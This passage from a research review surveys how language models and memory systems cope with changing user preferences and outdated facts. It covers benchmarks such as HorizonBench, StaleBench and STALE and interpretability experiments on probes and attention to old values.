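*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) has the clearest examples of rapid switching. In its task, the model must answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". Every 15 to 32 trials, without warning, all four correct answers reverse. A model that learns each word separately has to make four errors after a switch, while one that has learned that the answers reverse together needs only one error before it can reverse its answers to the other three words.

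In some sessions, models did this. Their accuracy was close to zero on the first trial after a switch, which means they were still giving the old answers. It rose to about 80% the next time a different word appeared. People in the corresponding group exceeded 90%.

The 80% figure comes only from sessions that Zeng and Wang selected for success on that second trial. A session with 12 switches, for example, needed at least ten correct answers out of 12 to qualify. Only 16.2% of sessions with the original open models qualified, compared with the fewer than 5% expected from guessing. Across all sessions with these models, accuracy on the second trial was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Sessions with larger models qualified more often.

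Further training on other sequences from the same kind of task raised the share of qualifying sessions to 76.1% and accuracy on the second trial to 77%. This training did not include the test sequences, but it did include cases in which all the answers reversed together. It resembles giving a Bayesian model both a hazard rate and a list of the possible goals. In the flight training, by contrast, every example had a fixed preference.

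The feedback was also unusually clear. After each trial, the researchers added the correct answer to the model's history, whatever the model had chosen. A model could therefore learn about a switch even if it kept giving the old answer, which is impossible in a bandit task when the model never tries the other arm.

### Low learning rates in stable tasks

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) measured how strongly models respond to each new result. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 chose between two planets 100 times per run, looking for gold. In one condition, gold appeared 75% of the time on one planet and 25% on the other. In another condition, it appeared 25% of the time on both.

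In 90% to 97% of runs with the least random settings, the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time, even when the planets were equally good. When one planet was better, they usually found it but rarely tried the other again. DeepSeek switched planets after only 2% of its failures and Gemini after 1%.

To describe this behaviour, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning rule. It keeps an estimated value V for each planet and updates the value of the chosen one by

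V_new = V + A × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the model finds gold and 0 if it does not, and A is the learning rate. With A = 0.2, a value of 0.75 falls to 0.6 after one failure and 0.48 after two. The fitted group averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.33, which means that between about two and seven failures in a row would halve a planet's value.

These rates don't show that the models would be slow to notice a change. A low learning rate is sensible when the probabilities stay the same, as they did here, because it stops the model from overreacting to bad luck. The fitted rates also depend on a second parameter, which describes how strictly the model picks the higher-valued option. In almost every condition, this parameter was at or near the maximum the researchers allowed, so the rule may not describe the models' behaviour well. Wang and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

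Low exploration is more worrying than the learning rate. Suppose the better planet's chance of gold drops from 75% to 25% while the other's rises to 75%. The model's estimate for the first planet gradually falls to 0.25, but if the model has rarely visited the second, it may still value that one at 0.25 or less. A higher learning rate would not help, because the model lacks evidence about the option it doesn't choose. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy described the same problem in systems that choose responses for a user.

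Samanta and colleagues found that models can also be too confident. After watching up to 100 flips of a biased coin, smaller models often kept their predictions too close to one half, while larger ones often made predictions much closer to 0 or 1 than the flips justified. An overconfident model would presumably have more to unlearn after a change, but the experiment didn't test this because each coin's bias stayed the same.

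### Why the results differ

Some of these failures happen before the user's preferences change. A model that cannot learn a user's taste from five choices has no estimate of that user's taste that could become outdated, and its errors come from assumptions about people in general. If the user's taste moves towards the typical one, such a model will appear to adapt. A test of drift therefore has to confirm that the model had learned the original preference. Zeng and Wang did this by excluding sessions in which the model had not mastered the answers before each switch.

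The strength of the feedback explains much of the remaining difference. In Zeng and Wang's task, one unexpected answer is conclusive, because the correct answers never vary between switches. In a bandit task whose probabilities swap between 75% and 25%, each failure of the previously better arm only triples the odds that a reversal has happened. If reversals happen about once in 24 trials, the odds against one start at 23 to 1, so a reversal becomes more likely than not only after three failures in a row. Some delay is therefore correct, and recovery within 20 trials is not necessarily slow, but choosing the same arm 800 times is a clear failure to adapt.

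A simultaneous reversal of all preferences is also easier to follow than most preference drift, which leaves many preferences unchanged. A model that had learned to reverse everything after one error would get the changed preference right but wrongly reverse the others.

Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are little guide to how well the best current assistants would do. The tasks leave out much of what an assistant deals with, including long histories, explanations and the chance to ask a question. None of the flight studies changes a user's preference midway. Doing so would connect the work on learning with the work on reversals.

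Feedback from real people is also much weaker than the feedback in these tasks. Qiu and colleagues told their 500 participants to choose flights in line with the preferences they had just stated, and the participants did so only 60% of the time. At that rate, a model that changed its estimate of someone's preferences after every contrary choice would repeatedly abandon a correct estimate, even if the person's preferences stayed the same.

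## Benchmarks of assistants whose users have changed

People talk to the same assistant for months, and their lives change in that time. Real chat logs rarely show when or why a preference changed, so researchers use a language model to generate the user, the changes and the conversations. This gives them the intended answer to every question, but the changes follow the model's predictions of how people change.

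### How HorizonBench creates a changing user

Li and colleagues represent each simulated user as a graph of personal details, relationships and linked preferences. Life events occur over six months, and each has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on the survey of 160 people. When an event does, a language model writes the event and clearly different new values for two to five linked preferences. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences, but later conversations may express them.

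One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she responds well to being comforted with stories and imagery. A fire then damages the restaurant, and in November she wins a heritage award. By December she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant for a "confidence jolt", and the model under test must choose among five replies: a story, a three-step plan, a series of questions, a burst of quick tips, and gentle empathy. All five suit the situation. The plan is correct because it matches her current preference, while the story matches her earlier one.

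Most questions test a preference that the user has not expressed for at least 30 days. If the preference has changed and the history contains the old value, that value is one of the five options, so the benchmark directly records when an assistant chooses it.

Li and colleagues also wanted to remove questions that a model could answer without knowing the user. They gave each question to five language models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered incorrectly. This left 4,245 of the 45,006 candidates, made up of 2,484 changed items and 1,761 unchanged ones.

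*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason for such a filter. It tested models on preferences that do not change, first with multiple-choice questions and then by asking whether a single option from the same question was suitable. Models scored far above chance on the multiple-choice questions and much closer to chance on the single options. In the multiple-choice version, they may have been picking the option that looked different from the other three.

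### What the models scored

Li and colleagues gave 25 models the whole history, which averages 163,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 400-page book. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. The models averaged 26.3%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

All 25 models were less accurate on changed items than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). The old-value rate averaged 29.2%, and every model exceeded the 25% that evenly spread errors would give. Among OpenAI's models, those that reason before answering did little better, averaging 28.7% against 29.9% for the others.

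A second set of histories tested whether the models were simply forgetting. These histories were shorter, at about 95,000 tokens, and the questions came within two weeks after the user last expressed the preference. The table compares these questions with the standard ones written by o3, one of the three language models that generated users.

| Condition | Accuracy on unchanged items | Accuracy on changed items | Changed-unchanged gap | Old-value rate |
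|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard histories (o3) | 28.9% | 26.0% | −2.9 | 38.2% |
| Short histories | 31.4% | 25.7% | −5.7 | 47.7% |

A shorter history helped slightly with unchanged preferences and not at all with changed ones, as one would expect if forgetting is only part of the problem. However, the two conditions use different questions, and only 233 of the 1,778 short-history questions concern changed preferences. Recent mentions of an old preference may also distract the model. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a remark explicitly described the old preference as out of date. When that remark was moved closer to the question, a Qwen model gave the old preference 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave it.

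### What one added sentence does

To separate finding the evidence from using it, Li and colleagues took 200 changed items and kept only the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. This cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. They then added one sentence in which the user says that her preference changed after the event and states the new one. They ran this test on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

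| Input | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose old value | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and added sentence | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Li and colleagues conclude that the models had the evidence but failed to infer the change from it.

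Two controls support this conclusion better for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised Astra's accuracy by 16.9 points, while an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no difference. For Argon, the paraphrase added 6.7 points and the inbox sentence 4.6, and neither gain is clearly different from zero.

The added sentence reveals both that the preference changed and what it changed to. A sentence that revealed only that the preference had changed would test more directly whether models overlook changes. GPT-6 Astra still answered half the questions wrong when the user had stated her new preference outright, so part of its difficulty must be in choosing a reply that fits a known preference. Gemma similarly struggled to pick flights even with a description of the user's tastes.

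### How much is due to the old preference

The average gap between changed and unchanged items is small. Models answered about 72% of questions wrongly even when the preference had never changed, so most of HorizonBench's difficulty is unrelated to change. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and treat retrieval as a separate source of difficulty. The old-value rate suggests an effect of similar size. If a model answers 75 of 100 changed items wrongly, a rate of 29.2% means it chose the old value in about 22 of them, compared with 19 if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

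Those extra errors come almost entirely from the users generated by o3, for whom the old-value rate was 38.2%. The rate was 25.7% for users generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those generated by Gemini 3 Flash, and these two models supplied 77% of the questions. Li and colleagues describe their results as consistent across generators, which is true of the changed-unchanged gap (between −2.5 and −2.9 for all three) but not of the old-value rate. The gap is therefore the more robust finding, although it is small.

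The 25% reference also assumes that the four wrong options are equally attractive. A language model wrote three of them to contrast as strongly as possible, while the old value came from the user's own profile and may suit her better for reasons unrelated to memory. A fairer baseline would be the rate at which models choose the old value without any history. The added-sentence test gives some reason to doubt that the options are equally attractive. Stating the change reduced GPT-6 Astra's errors, but the old value's share of the remaining errors hardly moved, from 52% to 48%. For Gemini 4 Argon, the share went from 56% to 55%. Either both models kept following a preference that the user had just said she no longer held, or something else about the old value led them to choose it.

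Random guessing is a poor reference for accuracy too. The filter keeps a question only if five models, judging without the full history, thought its correct option was wrong. A model that ignores the history and judges as they did will score well below 20%, which may be why GPT-5 scored only 13.5%. Li and colleagues reply that the gap and the old-value rate are measured relative to each model's own accuracy. Four of the 25 models had also served as filters, and both results hold for the other 21. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five filter models to be wrong, average accuracy rose to 38.9% and the gap was still −2.5 points.

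In about two-thirds of the histories, the user expresses the new preference more often than the old one. A model that counted evidence, like the fixed-goal model in the mug example, should do better in these histories. But for users generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, average accuracy was 21.5% when the new preference was more frequent and 29.2% when the old one was. For o3's users, the figures were 20.8% and 34.4%. Accuracy was higher when the new preference was more frequent only for Gemini 3 Flash's users, at 25.5% compared with 22.3%. Li and colleagues infer that the models' choices are largely independent of frequency. If so, the errors do not come from a prior strengthened by repetition, and theories based on adding up evidence do not describe these models well.

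The wording of the preferences also had a puzzling effect. Li and colleagues rewrote o3's conversations in two versions, one in which users stated their preferences plainly and one in which they only hinted at them. The old-value rate rose from 38.2% in the original conversations to 49.7% with plain statements and 58.8% with hints. They attribute this to plain wording making the old preference as noticeable as the new one, and to hints making the new one harder to infer. That is plausible, but the rate may instead have risen because only these turns were rewritten, which made them stand out from the rest of the conversation.

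Ambiguous questions do not explain the models' low scores. Li and colleagues showed three annotators the user's profile, the old value and what the user said about the life event, then asked which of five values described the user afterwards. The majority chose the designated value on 86.7% of 60 items, and all three did so on 42 (70%). On those 42 items, the 25 models were right only 29.9% of the time.

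However, the annotators had an easier task because they knew which event mattered and chose among named values instead of full replies. When asked to name the value behind a single reply, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were right about 82% of the time, so some errors on the benchmark probably come from replies that express their value unclearly.

### When searching the history makes things worse

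Many assistants search a long history and pass only the best matches to the model. Li and colleagues tested this on the changed items by replacing the history with ten turns chosen by shared words, similarity of meaning or recency. Accuracy fell for all five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which dropped from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. The old-value rate rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%.

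Search by shared words found the life-event conversation for 18.5% of items, slightly less often than picking turns at random would have (22.1%). It missed because a request for comfort before a debate, for example, resembles earlier requests for comfort and not a conversation about a fire. Mem0, a memory system that builds notes as conversations arrive, left GPT-4.1's accuracy almost unchanged. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did worse when working from their own notes than from the conversations themselves, although they were instructed to record any preference that had changed.

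Ten turns are a tiny part of a history of about 4,300. The comparison covers only changed preferences, so it does not show whether searching also harms results on unchanged ones. Guo and colleagues found that searching helped with unchanged preferences. In their longest histories, supplying the five most similar past exchanges improved results more than a reminder or worked examples did.

Searching can also fail in the opposite situation, when the old and new facts both match the question. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 public facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. If the memory contains one statement for each team, both match a question about the cyclist's current team because both name him. On the 468 facts in the test set, similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time.

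Sorting the two best matches by date put the current statement first in 92.5% of cases. But a language model then answers from the top five results, which still include the outdated statements. After sorting, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61.1% to 67.7%.

Murshed isolated the cause by comparing a memory system that kept outdated statements with one that overwrote them. Both systems returned the same top result for every question.

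| Memory | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates shown | GLM-4.6, no dates shown | Qwen2.5 14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps outdated statements | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Overwrites them | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the outdated statements lowered one model's score by 65.6 points and the other's by 29.5, even though the right answer was the top result. A tester who checked only the top result would have rated the two memories as equal. Showing the year of each statement nearly eliminated these losses. If the dates are reliable, showing them is a much easier fix than rebuilding the memory.

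Overwriting works only if the system recognises that two statements concern the same fact. A system that matched exact names returned the current statement first in 97.2% of cases, but in only 16.9% when later statements used a short form such as "Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard". Preferences rarely have names, so they are probably harder to match. Murshed also found that Graphiti, a memory system already in use, correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. Using them raised the share of top results that were current from 34.7% to 83.3%.

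### When memory is worse than none

An outdated memory can do more harm than having no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) gives a condition for when this happens. Suppose a system retrieves an outdated entry with probability ξ and follows it with probability η, and its valid entries raise its success rate by b. Memory then lowers performance overall if ξ × η > b. For example, if the system retrieves an outdated entry 80% of the time and follows it half the time, its valid entries must raise its success rate by more than 40 percentage points for memory to help overall.

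In the TEPA paper's main test, an agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and the correct choices reversed in the third quarter of the run. During the reversal, an agent whose memory only adds entries succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory. The paper's own system, TEPA, stops using an entry when enough new evidence contradicts it but keeps the entry in an archive. It succeeded on 95.0% of tasks during the reversal, making about two errors in 40 tasks while it gathered that evidence.

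A memory that overwrites old entries with new ones scored 21.0%, no better than the memory that only adds entries. It recorded only successful choices, and because it kept following the old entry and failing, it never had a success to replace that entry with. The bandit experiments had the same problem when a model never tried the other arm.

In a second test, simulated users reversed their preferences. After the reversal, the memory that only adds entries succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% without memory and 87.2% for a version of TEPA that tries out new entries before adopting them. Over the whole test, however, the TEPA version was statistically indistinguishable from having no memory. Recent feedback already determined the right answer, so a long-term memory could add little. The test therefore shows the harm of outdated entries but not much benefit from good ones.

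Scripted programs, not language models, made the choices in both tests. This isolates the effect of the memory, but a language model might notice that an entry looks old and disregard it. TEPA also relies on labels that identify which entries concern the same thing. Its success rate during the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7% when 20% of the labels were wrong. On an outside test with very long histories, TEPA scored zero, while the memory that only adds entries scored 35%.

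### Changes that the user never links

STALE contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without contradicting it. Half concern a single fact, like the move from Seattle to Portland, and half concern linked facts, like the cyclist's broken leg. Chao and colleagues test each scenario with three prompts. The first is a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second presupposes the old fact, as in a request for a maintenance plan for the bike she rides every day. The third is an open request, such as planning this week's commute, that mentions neither the old fact nor the new one.

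| System | Same fact: direct | Same fact: old fact assumed | Same fact: open | Linked fact: direct | Linked fact: old fact assumed | Linked fact: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| LightMem (memory system) | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
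| CUPMem (memory system) | 91% | 78% | 32% | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Of the language models tested on their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 55.2%. CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built on the much weaker GPT-4o mini, reached 68.0%. Whenever new information arrives, CUPMem checks whether older stored entries, including those on related topics, are still valid, and it bars the assistant from relying on any that are not.

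Almost every system did worst on questions that assumed the old fact. A model that could say the user no longer cycled would still write a bike maintenance plan when asked for one. Part of the cause may be a tendency to accept a question's assumptions, which would produce the same error in a model with no memory of the user. Some of the intended answers are also debatable, since a person with a broken leg might reasonably want her bike serviced while she recovers.

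The linked-fact scenarios vary in how strongly the new remark suggests a change. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions a scorpion that dry heat drove into their boot. A model is expected to infer that the user has moved, though they might be on holiday. Human experts reviewed every scenario, but the language model that wrote these clues was told to write as a mystery novelist and give subtle hints, so a cautious model may lose marks for waiting for better evidence.

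Every scenario in STALE contains a change, so the benchmark cannot measure false updates. A system that treated all its information about the user as doubtful would not be penalized.

### Updated memory, unchanged behaviour

When both remarks concerned the same fact, CUPMem answered 91% of direct questions correctly but only 32% of open requests. It had updated its memory, but its replies to open requests often failed to reflect the update.

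LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, shows where such failures can arise. For open requests, it retrieved the new information 67.8% of the time, but its answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those cases. The old entry also usually stayed in memory. When new information arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old entry in 60.5% of cases but classified it as needing an update in only 3.3% of these.

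Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, offer an explanation for the failures on open requests. Suppose a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas. If a draft reply recommends parks in Seattle without stating that the user lives there, a program that checks the draft's claims about the user may find nothing to correct. When Sun and He used GPT-5.5 as the checker, it caught the outdated assumption in 88% of cases for direct questions but only 38% for open requests.

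Their remedy starts from the memory instead of the draft. A language model identifies possible changes in the user's circumstances and supplies one quotation for the old state and one for the new. Ordinary code confirms that each quotation comes from a single memory entry and that the second is more recent. The system rewrites the draft if it conflicts with the current state. On STALE, this method reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version of their system, with the largest gains on open requests. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the search for changes, reached 69.2%.

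They also adapted 120 changed items from HorizonBench, asking for a free reply instead of a choice among five. The memory listed each preference before and after the change, taken from the benchmark's own records. The first drafts still followed the current preference only 30.8% of the time and the old one 29% of the time. Checking and rewriting the drafts raised the rate for the current preference to 45.8% and lowered the rate for the old one to 20%. The control followed the current preference 41.7% of the time, so most of this improvement came from a second look at the draft.

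Such checks can overcorrect. On test cases built to measure this, the earlier version wrongly treated valid information as outdated 5% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of case. The newer version did so at most 5% of the time, but it rewrote 80% of replies that had no conflict, mostly by adding a question to confirm something about the user. Three AI judges rated 56% to 94% of these questions unnecessary. A version that made only outright repairs rewrote 3% of such replies and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Neither HorizonBench nor STALE would have revealed this overcorrection. On 120 harder scenarios, the system did not improve results.

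### Where the benchmarks agree and conflict

In all these tests, giving a language model the new information was not enough to make the model use it. The measured harm from old information ranges from an average loss of under three points in HorizonBench to a loss of up to 65.6 points in StaleBench. Much of the difference comes from how the tests are designed. HorizonBench compares changed preferences with unchanged ones that are almost as hard, while StaleBench compares the same question with and without the outdated statements. StaleBench's comparison isolates the harm better, but it covers facts that someone stated outright.

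Overwriting old memory entries works when a later statement directly replaces an earlier one, as in StaleBench. It failed in Zhou and colleagues' reversal because the memory never received a replacement, and in some HorizonBench histories the only sign of change is an event that names no preference. A memory system's score therefore means little without a description of how users reveal their changes.

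The rankings of models also differ. GPT-5 followed preferences better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in Guo and colleagues' test of free replies, but scored lower on HorizonBench (13.5% against 19.5%). Guo and colleagues' test used preferences that do not change and had no filter like HorizonBench's, and either difference could explain the reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, scored well above OpenAI's models on both HorizonBench and STALE.

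### What generated users cannot show

In HorizonBench, a language model decides how an event changes a person, and that decision becomes the correct answer. When the event is the only evidence of the change, the tested model can succeed only if it has the same expectations as the first model about how people usually react. This rewards a good prior about people in general, which is useful, but it is a weak test of whether a model can follow someone who reacts unusually, such as a restaurant owner who wants stories more than ever after a fire.

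The changes are also abrupt and complete. A preference in HorizonBench jumps to a clearly different value, and each scenario in STALE contains a single change. Neither benchmark covers tastes that shift slowly, lapse and later return, or waver.

Change is probably far more common in these tests than in life. It affects 59% of HorizonBench's questions and every scenario in STALE. Of the 1,554 sustained interests of real people in PersonaMem-v3, 77% grew stronger through repeated engagement and 13% faded. Tuning an assistant to score well on STALE could make it abandon preferences its users still hold.

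Generated users don't respond to the assistant's mistakes either. A real person who received a story when she wanted a plan might say so, and the assistant could recover in one turn. She might also put up with it, or stop asking. A single question at the end of a fixed history can't measure how many turns the assistant takes to recover. One early comparison suggests that results are weaker on real conversations. *CAPTURE* (2026) tested a method for tracking preferences, and the method's advantage was largest on the paper's own generated users, smaller on HorizonBench and smallest on the histories of forty participants.

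## Experiments on the internal workings of language models

An assistant that gives its user's old preference, even though the new one is in its input, may have lost the new preference while processing the text, or may have kept it but failed to use it. A better memory would help only in the first case. Researchers can tell the two cases apart in open models because they can read and change the models' internal calculations.

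### Repeated updates

*When Context Changes* begins with a simple task in which a model reads a text that repeatedly reassigns a named variable and has to give the latest value. Unrelated lines pad the text to 20, 40 or 80 lines. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was right 91% of the time with two old values in 20 lines, but only 38% of the time with eight old values in 80 lines. It was almost always right on texts of the same length that never reassigned the variable. Of the model's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

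With eight old values, the most recent of them accounted for 44% of these errors, compared with 12.5% if the model had picked evenly among them. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which used a different procedure, found that earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models it tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which accuracy fell towards zero as old values accumulated, and telling the models to ignore those values made little difference.

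Stronger models stay accurate after far more updates. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave one of them on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 a harder task. Each log contained 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software files among 16 slots, and the models had to say what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Opus 4.8 on 18. Nine of Opus 4.8's 22 failures were answers that reached the length limit. When the prompt listed the final contents of every slot, both models answered all 40 questions correctly.

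This shows that working out the current state was the hard part, but it is weak evidence of a bias towards old values. In one failure, Opus traced an item correctly through 210 moves and then made a mistake. After so many moves, nearly every item has been in the slot at some point, so almost any wrong answer will be an item that was there earlier. The same researchers tested four reasoning models on bookings and schedules whose requirements changed. Each model chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and the remaining responses were incomplete or in the wrong format.

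### Reading the current value from the model

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises the list at each layer. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read information from these states. For each possible answer, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, then converts the sums into probabilities. If the probe works on dialogues outside its training data, the hidden states must contain the information in an accessible form.

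*When Context Changes* used probes on its own benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). The benchmark's core is 1,200 dialogues in which a user updates preferences about food, music or ways of learning, with 21 possible values. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 471 dialogues and an old one in 589. In those failures, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 82.2%. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave the current value only 3% to 6%. The probability was about seven points lower on failures than on correct answers, so the information was somewhat weaker but still present.

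However, many of these failures are disputable. In half the dialogues, the user later says they are "still thinking about" the old value, which a reader could reasonably take as a return to the old preference. That half accounts for 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value answers. When the researchers reworded the remark to say that the old value no longer applied, Qwen's accuracy on these dialogues rose from 12% to 63%, although it still gave the old value 26% of the time. They did not repeat the probe measurements on the reworded dialogues.

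A second study, *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026), seems to conflict with the first on what a probe can read. It examined eight open models in dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel. After a user changed a detail, probes identified the old and new values with 87% to 94% accuracy at the places where the user had mentioned them. But just before the model acted, a probe choosing between the two values picked the current one only 48% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

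The timing of the measurement may explain much of the difference. In CICM, the probe reads the hidden state after the question has named the preference, whereas Dokme and Heck read it before the model had named any detail. In a related test, supplying the name of the detail raised the accuracy of reading its value from 18–31% to 62–94%. Dokme and Heck's probe also had to handle unfamiliar wording, while CICM uses the same templates for training and testing. A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, since three of the larger models chose the current value in 76–82% of the cases the probe got wrong.

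Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found further evidence that timing matters. They gave models text about objects being put into boxes, taken out and moved, followed by a question about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the end of the text detected whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, but probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%. The model seems to gather the relevant information after the question appears, rather than keep a running record of every box. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identified a small group of components in Gemma and Llama models that retrieves an object's updated attribute when the model is asked for it.

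If preferences work the same way, a new preference does not overwrite the old one, and the two compete every time the user asks for something. Retracting a preference could also have side effects. Tang and colleagues found that models handle "remove the jar from Box 2" by suppressing the jar as an answer altogether, not just for Box 2. A model that did this with preferences might stop suggesting coffee at breakfast to someone who had given it up only in the evenings.

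### Attention to old values

A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier in a text into its current calculation. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and scores each position by how closely the two match. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and positions with larger weights contribute more to the result.

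CICM measured the share of attention that went to old values, out of the attention to old and current values combined. After adjustment for dialogue length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher in Qwen2.5-7B when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 1.2 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

Compared with dialogues of the same length without a conflicting update, dialogues containing one shifted attention towards the old value in all five models with reliable controls. This happened even when the model answered correctly, and four of the five made almost no errors in this test, so a shift in attention is not enough to cause a wrong answer.

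### Replacing parts of the model

To find out which components cause the error, researchers can run a model on two nearly identical prompts, one that it gets wrong and one that it gets right. They then copy a single component's output from the successful run into the failed one and measure how far the answer recovers. Suppose the correct answer scores 2 points below the old value in the failed run and 3 points above it in the successful run, a difference of 5 points. If the replacement puts the correct answer 1.9 points ahead, it has restored 3.9 of the 5 points, or 78%.

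For Qwen, the successful prompts had the same values in the same places, but the earlier values belonged to other variables. The researchers ran similar tests on Pythia-160M, which is small enough that they could test every attention head.

| Change | Model | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace hidden states in late layers | Qwen2.5-7B | Restores 78% of the gap | Early and middle layers: −0.5% |
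| Replace the keys of old values | Qwen2.5-7B | Restores 49% of the gap | Key of the current value: −21% |
| Replace selected inputs to one head's key | Pythia-160M | Restores 75% of the gap | Random inputs: 6% |
| Remove heads that favour old values | Pythia-160M | Corrects 38% of old-value errors | Random heads: 9% |

The results for keys are the most informative, because a key affects only how strongly a position attracts attention. Late hidden states are close to the output, so replacing them may simply carry over the right answer from the successful run.

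In Pythia, the error often developed after the update. Repairing the key of the new value corrected 93% of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came between them.

Dokme and Heck found that the influence of an update can fade in larger models too. Right after a change, all eight models depended more on the user's mention of the new value than on the mention of the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. A model can therefore respond correctly at first and return to the old value later. A test of recovery lag would miss this if it stopped at the first correct answer.

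They also took cases where a model had used an outdated value in a conversation with a simulated user, and prevented the model from attending to the mention of that value. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) in Qwen2.5-7B and 47 of 121 (39%) in Llama-3.1-8B, while hiding unrelated text corrected 7% to 11%. For Llama, this is stronger evidence that mentions of outdated values cause errors than the attention measurements in CICM are.

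But competition from old values accounts for only part of the problem. In 687 cases, Qwen left a detail the user had asked for out of a database search. It favoured a wrong value in only 38 of them. In another 197, it did not favour a wrong value and recognised that the detail mattered, but still left it out. CUPMem failed similarly on open requests, often giving outdated replies even though its memory was up to date.

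### How old values can win

*When Context Changes* explains the competition with a model that has a single attention layer and copies one value from the text. The model copies each value with a probability equal to that value's share of attention, which is proportional to e^s, where s is the value's score.

Suppose the current value has a score of 2 and each old value has a score of 1. With one old value, a softmax gives the current value a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. With three old values, this falls to 48%, so the old values together are more likely than the current one. With six, it falls to 31%. The current value's score stays the same throughout, so the model can fail more often without losing any information.

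This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in the experiments gave their most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. With three old values, each has a probability of only about 17%, so the models would still give the current value. A model gives an old value only if it assigns that value a higher probability than the current one.

The way many models represent position shows how that can happen. They rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so an attention score can rise and fall with distance. In a simplified case, the score is the cosine of an angle that completes a full turn every ten positions. A current value one position back scores 0.81 and an old value five positions back scores −1, so the current value gets about six times as much attention. After five more words, the scores are −0.81 and 1, and the old value gets about six times as much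 attention as the current one.

Real models combine many such rotations and can learn to favour recent text, but this method of representing position does not guarantee that they will. Each further update also adds an old value that might score well.

### Redirecting attention

If attention selects the wrong value, changing the attention scores should correct the answer. The researchers added a number β to the current value's scores and subtracted it from the old values' scores, in selected heads and without retraining. In the example with three old values, β = 1 raises the current value's score from 2 to 3 and lowers each old value's score from 1 to 0, which increases the current value's probability from 48% to 87%.

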